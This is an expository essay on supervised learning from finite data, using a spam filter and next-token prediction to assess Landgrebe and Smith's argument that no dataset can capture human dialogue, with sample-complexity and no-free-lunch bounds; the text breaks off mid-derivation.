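# Supervised learning from finite examples of unboundedly varied behaviour: the case of human dialogue

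## Learning from input-output pairs and what "unbounded variance" means

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program fits a model to examples that pair an input with the wanted output. The aim is to get correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Engineers use it to sort mail, transcribe speech and build the language models behind today's chatbots. The set of examples is always finite, but human conversation has no practical limit to its variety, because people keep producing sentences that nobody has produced before. Whether a finite set can ever be enough to learn such behaviour is disputed. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that no collection of dialogue data could be. Judging that claim requires a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a spam filter.

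### A spam filter

The input, *x*, is an email, and the output, or label, *y*, is either spam or not spam. A training set is a finite list of *m* pairs (*x*, *y*), and a learning algorithm turns the list into a predictor *h*, a rule that labels any email.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) is a public training set of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. It stores each email as 57 numbers instead of text. Of these, 48 give the frequencies of particular words ("remove", "internet", "order"), six give the frequencies of particular characters, and three measure runs of capital letters.

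A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest loss for a filter is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging it over the training set gives the training error:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of training emails that } h \text{ labels wrongly}}{m}$$

Users care about a different quantity, the error on new mail. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, define it as the probability that *h* mislabels an email drawn at random from a distribution *D*, which the learner does not know:

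$$L_D(h) = P_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Generalisation means correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data, and this second error measures how far a predictor falls short of that. Filters built on Spambase typically misclassify about 7 percent of emails. Both kinds of mistake count equally in that average, though blocking a good email is much worse than letting an advertisement through. A filter that blocks no good emails in the collection lets through 20 to 25 percent of the spam. A designer can build that preference into the loss by giving a blocked good email a larger penalty.

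Low training error does not guarantee low error on new cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a filter that memorises every email the user has marked as spam, and bins a new email only if it matches one of them. Its training error is zero. If new mail had the same proportion of spam as the Spambase dataset and no exact repeats, the filter would bin nothing and be wrong about 39 percent of the time. This gap between training error and error on new cases is usually called overfitting.

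A filter that picks out telltale words does better because its designer has assumed that certain words matter wherever they appear. The 4,601 examples do not favour this rule over the memorising one, which fits them at least as well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate it with animals. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid that food afterwards, but rats that get an electric shock after eating do not, even after repeated trials. B. F. Skinner's hungry pigeons got food at regular intervals whatever they did, and they kept repeating whatever they had been doing when it arrived. Unlike the pigeons, which accepted any coincidence, the rats have a built-in restriction on what they treat as a cause. Learning cannot succeed without some restriction of this sort. Strong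 assumptions reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but the learner is stuck with them if they are wrong.

### Training mail and delivered mail

So far we have used a single distribution *D* for both the mail in the training set and the mail that arrives later, but their distributions can differ. The training distribution describes how likely different cases are to appear in the data a model is trained on, and the deployment distribution describes how likely they are to appear when the model is used.

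Spambase shows how easily the training distribution can differ from the one a filter meets in use. Its good mail came from the collectors' own work and personal files, so the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of a legitimate email. These clues are useful in George's own filter but useless in one for a dentist in Leeds, although every label in the training set is correct. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository page, a general-purpose filter would need either to hide such clues from the learner or to draw on a very wide collection of good mail. Any difference between the two distributions counts as distribution shift, and some kinds do far more harm than others.

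The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives a probability above zero, and it is much larger than any sample. An email moving George's three o'clock meeting to the canteen may not be among the 4,601, but it could easily have been, so it lies inside the support. An email in Icelandic probably had almost no chance of being included. Cases that the training distribution makes very unlikely or impossible are called out of distribution. An email can therefore be missing from the training data by chance or because it was never likely to be there, and a filter that handles the canteen email well may fail on the Icelandic one. This distinction matters a great deal in dialogue, because almost every long message is literally new.

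### Text that supplies its own labels

People sorted the Spambase emails by hand. Conversation seems to need far more labelling, since every remark would need a correct reply as its label. Training a language model avoids most of this work because the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text. In "So long and thanks for all", the input "So long and thanks for" has the label "all", the input "So long and thanks" has the label "for", and so on back to the start. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the sequence of words as "its own supervision". *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) treats this training as ordinary supervised learning, with a special marker at the start of each document so that even the first word has an input.

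The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, with a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The text continues with "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it had continued with "that", the loss would have been about 2.53. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over an enormous body of text.

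To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes this from training, where the input is always the real preceding text, whatever the model would have predicted. Chatbots also go through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen prompts paired with desired replies. Most then go through reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores given to its own outputs and so is not supervised learning in the sense used here.

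The free labels have a drawback. They record what somebody wrote next, which may have been a poor reply.

Predicting one token at a time may look like too small a task to amount to conversation. The chain rule of probability shows otherwise. For any sequence of tokens,

$$p(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T) = p(x_1) \times p(x_2 \mid x_1) \times p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \times \cdots \times p(x_T \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

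*Working with Sequences*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through the example "the cat sat". If "the" has probability 0.05 as an opening, "cat" has 0.01 after "the", and "sat" has 0.2 after "the cat", then the phrase has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001. Multiplying the next-token probabilities in this way is exact for every distribution over sequences. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the converse, that any assignment of probabilities to whole strings has an equivalent next-token form. The probability of a token after a given opening is the total probability of all strings that begin with the opening plus that token, divided by the total for all strings that begin with the opening. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore be a perfect model of entire conversations.

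The chain rule conditions each word's probability on all the words before it, but older language models used only the last few. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a bigram model, which replaces the probability of "blue" after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" with its probability after "beautifully" alone. This is a Markov assumption, an approximation the modeller adds. It fits conversation badly, since a joke over coffee can depend on something a guest said over the soup.

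It also does not require an unchanging process. Dive into Deep Learning separately adds stationarity, the assumption that the rule linking past entries to the next one stays the same over time, to justify pooling examples from different positions in a text. This assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. A rule that takes the whole preceding conversation as its input can give different answers in the first minute and the tenth because the input has changed. Actual models fall short of this ideal because their context window, the stretch of preceding text they can use, is bounded, and the language itself may change after training ends.

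The chain rule does not supply the probabilities, and neither does counting. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the whole web is too small for counting how often a given word follows a given sentence-long history, because people invent new sentences all the time. Any estimate for a long history has to be based on similar histories.

### Four meanings of "unbounded variance"

Landgrebe and Smith speak of the "variance" of conversation and call the possible ways of forming an utterance "practically infinite". They mean the number of different cases the behaviour includes. "Variety" is a safer word for this, since statisticians use "variance" for something else. "Unbounded variance", used loosely, can refer to at least four claims, any of which can be true without the others.

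"Unbounded variance" can mean that there are too many possible inputs for a dataset to cover. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at around 10⁴ tokens and a text of several paragraphs at around 100 tokens, which makes 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible choices at each step there would be 10¹⁰⁰, while C4, a large web corpus, contains roughly 10¹¹ tokens. A customer who types three paragraphs about a broken boiler has almost certainly sent a message that no dataset contains. But the same arithmetic applies to emails, and 4,601 of them were enough to build a spam filter that is right 93 percent of the time, so a vast number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent learning. Filtering spam is an easy task, though, because 57 numbers preserve most of the information needed for a yes-or-no answer.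 The right reply to the boiler customer depends on details that word frequencies don't record.

How often rare cases occur depends on their probabilities, which can't be found by counting the possibilities. Suppose two pharmacy telephone lines are both open to an endless range of questions. On one, fifty questions make up 99 percent of the calls. On the other, half the callers ask something nobody has asked before, such as whether a blood-pressure tablet dropped into a fish tank will harm the fish. A record of past calls is far more useful on the first line. The second line has a long tail, meaning cases that are each improbable but together make up a large share of the total. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same pattern in single tokens, where the odd, improbable ones together have enough probability that random sampling picks them often and produces weird sentences. Landgrebe and Smith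 say that in face-to-face talk, each combination of words with gesture, expression and tone is a rare event.

Then there is the question "How was your weekend?", which is short and common and has thousands of perfectly good answers. Here the variety lies in the output. Its measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the output once the input is known:

$$H(Y \mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

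The conditional entropy is zero if the input determines the output, and about 10 bits if every input leaves a thousand equally likely replies. In the four-word example above, with "all" at 0.44, it is about 1.75 bits for that one input. No model's average loss on new text can fall below the conditional entropy, measured in the same units, however much data the model was trained on. Even a perfect model of weekend talk therefore could not predict which film a particular person saw. It would not need to, because a conversation requires only one acceptable reply at each turn. A test that requires the exact words a human used will mark down good replies along with bad ones. Entropy is only a rough guide to how many replies are acceptable, since it also counts the rude and mistaken things people say.

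Statistical variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. It applies to numerical quantities, such as the length of a pause in conversation, but not to sentences themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that no pause is shorter than one second and that the chance of a pause lasting longer than *t* seconds is *t*⁻¹·⁵. The mean pause is then three seconds. Pauses of up to *T* seconds contribute 3(√*T* − 1) to the average squared length, which is 27 for *T* = 100 and 297 for *T* = 10,000. This contribution grows without limit, so the variance is infinite, and sample averages converge slowly to the mean. Real pauses have a maximum length because conversations end, so their variance is finite.

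A quantity can take infinitely many values and still have finite variance. Pauses of between zero and ten seconds, for example, have a variance of at most 25. The spam filter's 0-or-1 loss has a variance of at most ¼, however many different emails there are. A tester can therefore estimate an error rate from a moderately sized random sample of the deployment distribution, even when the behaviour being tested is endlessly varied. The dispute over dialogue is mainly about the number of possible inputs, the weight of the rare ones and the range of acceptable replies, and Landgrebe and Smith's case does not depend on infinite statistical variance.

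## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no dataset can cover human dialogue

Jobst Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In a 2019 paper that is almost entirely about conversation, they argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's, is impossible. Their premise is that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they reason, no program can produce such dialogue. They consider mastery of dialogue necessary for AGI, so they conclude that AGI is impossible. The last two steps depend on what one counts as general intelligence and matter much less here than the premise, which rules out what anyone who fits a model to dialogue data is trying to build.

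Landgrebe and Smith set a high standard for mastery. The machine must hold spoken conversations of any length, see the person it is talking to, and do more than react to questions, and the person must never have to make the special effort that people make with machines. A chatbot that only types fails this test however well it writes, so the reasons behind the premise are more informative than the verdict.

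### Large enough and similar enough

Landgrebe and Smith's account of machine learning is close to the one given above for the spam filter. They say that a trained model computes "undesired outputs" when it is applied to data from a different distribution. Learning works only when the set of labelled pairs is "sufficiently large" and the new inputs are "sufficiently similar" to those in the set.

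Landgrebe and Smith say that the meaning of both phrases is a question of mathematics. That is right, but they never calculate a sample size or define a measure of similarity. Instead they name three hurdles that they think no dataset can clear:

1. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for applying any known type of mathematical model.
2. Its variety is inexhaustible, as great as that of human culture as a whole, so there can never be enough data.
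3. A good reply depends on interpreting what the other person said, and the words alone do not contain the interpretation.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that existing recordings would not help. YouTube interviews are too stylised to cover more than a small fraction of the variety of human dialogue. Siri and Alexa logs record people talking to machines, so they are useless for learning how people talk to each other.

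### Mary, Jack and the missing Markov property

Landgrebe and Smith base their case against known types of model on an example. In round 7 of a conversation, Mary says something that Jack can only understand by going back to round 3. It reminds him of an experience of his that Mary knows nothing about, and he replies with that in mind. Mary cannot see how the reply follows, though it is coherent to Jack. They call such replies "erratic" and conclude that no formula can relate an utterance to what preceded it.

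Landgrebe and Smith then go through the available models. Differential equations can describe heat spreading from a source, but a conversation has far too many variables. Stochastic process models, which describe random change over time, require, they say, that each change be independent of the past and that the statistical pattern stay the same. Brownian motion, which analysts use for share prices, also requires the changes to follow a bell curve. In hidden Markov models, unobserved states produce the utterances, and each state depends only on the one before it. Dialogue violates all of these conditions. Landgrebe and Smith class neural networks as a subclass of stochastic models and expect them to fail for the same reasons. They say recurrent networks, then a common choice for sequences, do well on road traffic and electricity consumption because those series are repetitive and vary little.

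Dialogue does lack the Markov property if the "state" is the latest utterance. That rules out models that look only at the latest utterance. It does not rule out a model that conditions on the whole conversation, since the chain rule holds for every distribution over sequences. One can even restore the Markov property by defining the state differently. Let *u*ₜ be the utterance at round *t*, and let the state be the entire transcript so far, *s*ₜ = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₜ). Then

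$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

because *s*ₜ already contains all the earlier states. Round 3 is simply part of the input at round 7.

The drawback is that long transcripts almost never recur, so the model has to rely on similar ones, as with any long history of words. This is a serious difficulty with data and inductive bias, but it does not show that the right type of model is missing.

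The argument from stationarity fails in much the same way. Brownian motion requires independent, stationary increments, but that requirement does not apply to neural networks just because they belong to the same broad family. Even simple statistical models do without it. For example, a standard autoregressive model can describe a river that tends to fall back after a flood, where changes in level depend on how high the river already is. Conversation does change over the years in ways that a fixed dataset misses, but that is a reason to worry about distribution shift.

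Jack's private memory is a harder matter, because it isn't in the transcript at all. Call the memory *m*. The probability of his reply given the transcript is then an average over all the memories he might have:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{transcript}) = \sum_m P(m \mid \text{transcript}) \, P(\text{reply} \mid \text{transcript}, m)$$

The left-hand side is still well defined, but it has a high conditional entropy. A machine that takes Jack's place has to say something sensible and stay consistent with any background it has mentioned. It doesn't have to predict the summer his brother sank the canoe, just as it doesn't have to predict the film somebody saw at the weekend.

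The word "erratic" also covers two opposite ideas. Landgrebe and Smith compare an erratic utterance to a nuclear event in radioactive decay, which is purely random and unrelated to anything before it. Jack's reply, by contrast, depends on round 3, round 7 and his own past. Decay is also a poor example of something that mathematics can't handle, since in the next subsection they use it to illustrate the regular change over time that differential equations describe well.

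### Whether a rare combination is an unlearnable one

A model may condition on the whole transcript, but someone must still collect enough transcripts to train it. A long appendix to the 2019 paper lists the sources of variety in dialogue: the setting, the speakers' roles, dialect, tone, pauses, interruptions, gestures and lies. These also affect one another. For example, the wrong facial expression can make a condolence sound cynical. Landgrebe and Smith infer that every combination is rare, and that nobody could gather enough examples of each.

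In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that after a very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and after a few more there are more than stars in the universe. They conclude that the training material is unobtainable. Their counting is sound, like the earlier arithmetic for possible texts.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a learner must have seen a combination to handle it. Addition shows that this is not true in general. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so almost all of them will be missing from any list of worked sums. Yet adding column by column involves only 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and a learner that picks up the column rule can add any pair. If each pair instead had an arbitrary answer, like the entries in a telephone directory, the combinations would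 be just as rare, but no number of examples would help with the missing ones.

The argument therefore depends on how far dialogue resembles addition and how far it resembles the directory. Landgrebe and Smith use a pair of sentences to show how hard dialogue is. A salmon caught a smelt "because it was quick", but an otter caught it "because it was slow". On their reading, the quick animal and the slow animal are both the salmon, and understanding this requires knowing which animals hunt which. They add that infinitely many harder cases are possible. That is no doubt true, but the example also counts against their argument, because the fact that otters eat salmon helps with any number of other sentences about otters, so one piece of knowledge serves many rare cases.

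Landgrebe and Smith allow that there could eventually be enough training data for narrow dialogues, such as telephone calls to book a haircut or a hotel room. Customers vary their language less in these calls, speaking clearly and keeping to stock phrases if that gets a boring task over with quickly. On this basis, Landgrebe and Smith expected systems that could satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term.

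This exception weakens the argument more than it seems to. Haircut calls also vary without limit, since a parent might call, for example, about a toddler with chewing gum in its hair. If a dataset can still be good enough for such calls, it is because most of them are common cases, like the fifty usual questions on the pharmacy line. The difference between booking a haircut and talking about anything at all is then one of degree, and the paper gives no measure of where to draw the line.

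Landgrebe and Smith cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as evidence. It did well on some basic tasks, including translation and filling gaps in text, but correctly answered only 4.1 percent of the questions in a question-answering test, which they describe as the only dialogue-related task in its evaluation. They give "Largest state in the US by land mass?" as a typical question.

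The figure was weak evidence even then. It measures how well a model recalls facts without training on that task, and the same paper maintains that question answering has nothing to do with the kind of conversation that would indicate AGI. It was also the score of a single early model. Today's language models, which still begin with next-token prediction, routinely answer such questions, so 4.1 percent was not the method's limit.

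### Interpretations that nobody records

Landgrebe and Smith use the sentence "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" to show how much of an utterance's meaning can lie outside its words. If the speakers are two British tourists planning a trip to Normandy, the closing times of the Somme battlefield memorials may matter. If they are truck drivers from Oklahoma, they are probably going from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana, and should worry about delays on Interstate 49. Landgrebe and Smith also cite the linguist Jef Verschueren, who tried to spell out everything implied by "Go anywhere today?" and had not finished after fifteen lines.

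A listener interprets a remark before answering it, and no recording captures that interpretation. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that there can never be training data for how one utterance depends on another, because this essential step is always missing. Lies make the problem worse, since liars have strong reason to leave no trace of their deception.

Missing context is a harder problem than the lack of a Markov property, because transcripts leave out the room, the faces and the speakers' shared past, however many are collected. But it doesn't follow that what is unrecorded can't be learned. Interpretations affect what people say next, and the truck drivers may well mention the interstate within a sentence or two. Landgrebe and Smith accept that interpretations are observable "only indirectly", through later utterances, and that this is as true for the people in a conversation as for an outsider.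 Participants also have a body and a lifetime of experience to help them guess, and Landgrebe and Smith think a machine would need these too. How far text can make up for their absence is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for place names than for raised eyebrows.

### From dialogue to complex systems

Three years later, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) made the argument more general in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer could run. Complex systems, as they define them, have properties such as chaos, where tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and a boundary with their surroundings that keeps changing. The book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT,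 as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*, her introduction to a symposium on the book in *Cosmos + Taxis*.

The claim about data also became stronger. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes two versions of it. In the first, nobody can even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to a conversation as a whole. In the second, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". The second is stronger because collecting more data cannot help if there is no distribution to sample. It is plausible only if it means that conversation has no single, stable distribution, because it varies with the speakers and the times. It is then a claim about the gap between training and deployment, and the size of that gap can be measured. On the weaker version, Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably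 did give responses appropriate to whole conversations, though without understanding them.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, makes a more general objection to the word "impossible". He separates an "Epistemic Cannot" (nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a "Logical Cannot" (there could not be one). Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, he says, but their evidence supports only the first. He contrasts this with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. The book contains no such proof. Rapaport compares its argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith left the same gap in 2019, when they described the hurdle in terms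 of any "known" type of model but concluded in the syllogism that there can be none.

Landgrebe and Smith expect little from future mathematics. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution greater than the invention of the calculus: "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same.

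Their 2024 answer to him is that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which probably has a biological basis. Mathematics describes regularities, they say, and complex systems are irregular. People don't even understand how a foraging parrot copes with a new situation. This is still not a proof, and it is in tension with Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 observation that optimisation algorithms can create models that humans would be unable to construct explicitly. So a limit on the equations people can write down doesn't necessarily limit what training can find. Training does need regularities in the data, and conversation has many, but the dispute is over whether it has enough.

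### Whether the model has to be exact

Rapaport also objects that an imperfect model might be good enough. He points out that people often miss puns, and that a person under pressure may give the wrong response to a cry for help. He takes the book's demand for an "adequate" model to be a demand for a perfect one. Landgrebe and Smith reply that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody knows how to emulate human intelligence at any level of exactness.

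They have a point about the definition. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's definition, under which a model may be approximate provided that its deviation from reality is "irrelevant to the fulfilment of the requirements" it was built to meet. How much deviation is acceptable therefore depends on the requirements. For dialogue, the 2019 paper measures accuracy by how often the machine's utterances match human expectations, and requires a high level throughout the conversation. This standard is demanding but does not require exactness.

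The book argues against approximation on the grounds that complex systems are chaotic, so the results of an approximate model "will deviate exponentially from reality". Weather forecasts have this problem, and in *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that a machine can at best emulate the human mind partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Yet people find tomorrow's forecast useful, and how accurate an approximation must be depends on its use. Simon gives the example of spaceflight. The equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution, but approximations were good enough for NASA to hit an asteroid 7 million miles away and change its path.

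Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, also argues that failing to copy one person's brain does not rule out building something with human-level intelligence. Similarly, nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but a model can generate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do, even if none matches a storm now at sea.

The distinction applies to Mary and Jack. Predicting Jack's actual words is like predicting where a storm will make landfall, and chaos or a hidden memory may make it hopeless. Producing a reply that a person in his position might have given is like generating a realistic storm. A supervised learner trained on dialogue only needs to produce such a reply, although small faults could still add up over a long exchange.

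Landgrebe and Smith accept that ChatGPT's output resembles a human's to some extent, but they argue that a computer can produce output like a complex system's without being a complex system itself. This may be a good reply to someone who claims that ChatGPT has a mind, but it does little to support the argument about dialogue. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith set aside the question of consciousness and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and converse with people. A machine would succeed at conversation if its output were close enough to a human's for long enough.

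Simon attributes a second argument to Landgrebe and Smith. It holds that humans cope with complex systems such as markets and the weather, that a computer could cope with them only by modelling them adequately, and that brains are therefore not computers. He objects that people mostly muddle through, for example by packing both sun lotion and an umbrella. If muddling through counts as coping, rough models may be enough for a computer as well. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument is flawed but say they do not make it in the book.

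### ChatGPT as narrow AI

Another contributor to the symposium agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible but thinks they underrate how much machines can learn about dialogue from text. Language models can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He adds that people in familiar situations often behave like automatons, recognising the context, knowing where the exchange has to end up and steering towards it. He expected machines to win Turing's imitation game before long, as easily as they win at chess.

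Landgrebe and Smith's response to him deals with machine evolution and human-machine hybrids, but does not address the volume of text. Their closest answer is their count of possible conversations, which they give in reply to a different critic. Neither the amount of text nor the number of possible conversations settles the matter. A person can converse after encountering far less language than a model does, so covering every conversation can't be necessary. But a huge collection of web text may still contain very little of the face-to-face talk that the 2019 paper discusses.

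In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep their core argument despite machines' success at conversation, and extend it to large language models. Their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) dismisses the objection that brains are physical systems and therefore computable, and argues that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine the evidence from benchmarks. Faulty benchmarks would be a good reason to distrust high scores, but they would not be evidence that dialogue is unlearnable.

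In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith class ChatGPT as narrow AI, alongside translation software, because it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. They grant that this gives it a very large repertoire, but argue that general intelligence would have to deal with truly new situations. Their examples of narrow dialogue in 2019 were about haircuts and hotel rooms, but by 2024 the category had to include a system that would discuss almost anything.

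Whether the classification helps their case depends on what "pertain" means. If it means that the training data must contain a close match to the prompt, the claim is false, since ChatGPT answers messages that nobody has written before. If it means only that the data must contain relevant words, facts and patterns, the claim may well be true, but then most human conversation also pertains to the training material, and a finite dataset could cover much of it. Testing the claim requires knowing in advance which prompts fall outside the training material. Otherwise, any prompt that gets a good answer can be classified afterwards as one the data covered.

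## How many examples are enough when training and use match

Landgrebe and Smith require a "sufficiently large" training set but never work out how large that is. For the simplest case, where the training and deployment distributions are the same, learning theory gives an answer that does not include the number of possible inputs.

### Counting rules instead of inputs

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of candidate rules, *H*, and one of them is right for every input. The learner sees *m* examples, drawn independently at random, and picks any rule that fits them all. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, presents a theorem from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning that gives a sufficient number of examples:

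$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here |*H*| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate on new inputs that the user will tolerate, and δ is the risk the user accepts that an unlucky sample will lead to a rule with a higher error rate. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, 1 percent error and 99 percent confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, ln|*H*| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The sum of the two logarithms divided by 0.01 is 69,775, so about 70,000 examples are enough.

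To prove this, call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 0.99, so it agrees with all 69,775 with probability below 10⁻³⁰³. There are about 10³⁰¹ rules, so the chance that even one bad rule fits every example is at most about 10³⁰¹ × 10⁻³⁰³, or 1 percent. If no bad rule fits every example, the learner can pick any rule that does, and it will be wrong on at most 1 percent of inputs.

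The calculation would be the same if the inputs were the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of a few paragraphs, because examples eliminate wrong rules, and a rule that is wrong 1 percent of the time soon gets one of them wrong. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only 69 examples, and raising the confidence from 99 percent to 99.9999 percent adds about 900. Halving the tolerated error, however, doubles the number of examples, and no finite number guarantees zero error.

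The examples do have to be a random sample. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with the sixteen strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its first digit. If the training set is the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. A random half of the strings would almost certainly include both labels.

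Conversation also breaks the assumption that one rule is right every time, since people answer "How was your weekend?" in thousands of ways. A second version of the bound drops that assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

$$L_D(h) \leq L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *L_S* is the training error and *L_D* the error on new cases, as before. Keeping the gap between them below one percentage point, again with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and 99 percent confidence, takes about 3.5 million examples. That is fifty times as many, but the number of possible inputs still plays no part. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, apply this version to an engineer who tests 100 million finished models on 20,000 fresh examples and keeps the best. The formula puts the gap for the chosen model below 2.4 percentage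 points (they print 3.4), so even a search on that scale barely overfits.

### Arbitrary rules and merely smooth ones

Both bounds depend on the learner having ruled out most conceivable rules in advance. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 possible emails, the learner has seen labels for 900 of them, and any labelling of the rest is allowed. Then 2¹⁰⁰ labellings fit the training data, and each unseen email is spam in exactly half of them, so the examples contain no information about how to label the other 100.

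This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorem. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the average runs over all possible labellings, each with equal weight, and every learning algorithm then has the same error rate on unseen inputs:

$$\frac{|Y| - 1}{|Y|}$$

where |*Y*| is the number of possible labels. That is 50 percent for a spam filter and 99.9 percent for a choice among a thousand replies, exactly what random guessing would achieve. The filter that memorises old spam and the filter that looks for telltale words come out equal.

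The finite-class bound gives the same result. *N* possible inputs can be labelled as spam or not spam in 2ᴺ ways, so ln|*H*| is about 0.69*N*, and guaranteeing at most 1 percent error takes about 69 examples for every possible input. The number of inputs matters here because the rule has a separate, arbitrary entry for each one, like the telephone directory.

Few real problems look like that. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if all histories of the sky's colour were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real datasets have structure by using trained networks to compress the labels. Random labels almost never compress, but the labels in most of the tables and image collections they tried compressed to well below their original size. The theorem is still correct, and it shows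 that learning needs some restriction or preference among rules, as the rat and pigeon examples suggested.

Smoothness, the obvious restriction that similar inputs should get similar outputs, is not enough when inputs have many dimensions. If a function has 100 variables and the range of each is divided into ten intervals, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells, and a smooth function can behave in one cell almost independently of how it behaves in distant ones. A learner that assumes only smoothness therefore needs examples in or near most of the cells, which is infeasible. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

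Each Spambase email is described by 57 numbers, so dividing the space in the same way gives 10⁵⁷ cells, of which the 4,601 emails can occupy at most 4,601. Yet a filter trained on these emails is right 93 percent of the time. So either the rule that separates spam from other email has more structure than smoothness, or real emails fill only a small part of the space, and probably both are true.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of structure. For smooth functions of *d* variables, the average squared error of the best methods shrinks in proportion to

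$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and *p* measures smoothness. With *p* = 1, which roughly means that the function has a maximum steepness, and *d* = 100, halving the error takes 2⁵¹ times as much data, or about two million billion times. *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (2019) describes how this changes for functions built up in layers from simpler ones. Kohler and Krzyżak showed that suitable neural networks then learn at a rate in which the number of inputs to each simple piece replaces *d*. If a function of 100 variables combines them two at a time, halving the error takes about four times as much data.

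Later work extends the result. In *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the piece with the most inputs determines the rate. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions on sets* (2026) also covers data that fill only a low-dimensional part of the space, and there the hardest piece determines the rate. These theorems apply only to functions built from such pieces, and whether conversation is built this way depends on the structure of language.

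### Preferring short rules

A learner does not need a fixed list of candidates. It can consider every rule that someone could write down, as long as it prefers rules with short descriptions. Suppose each rule has a description in bits, in a code where no description is the beginning of another, and the learner picks the shortest rule that fits the examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, state the guarantee for this learner. If the right rule has a description of *k* bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on new cases is at most

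$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

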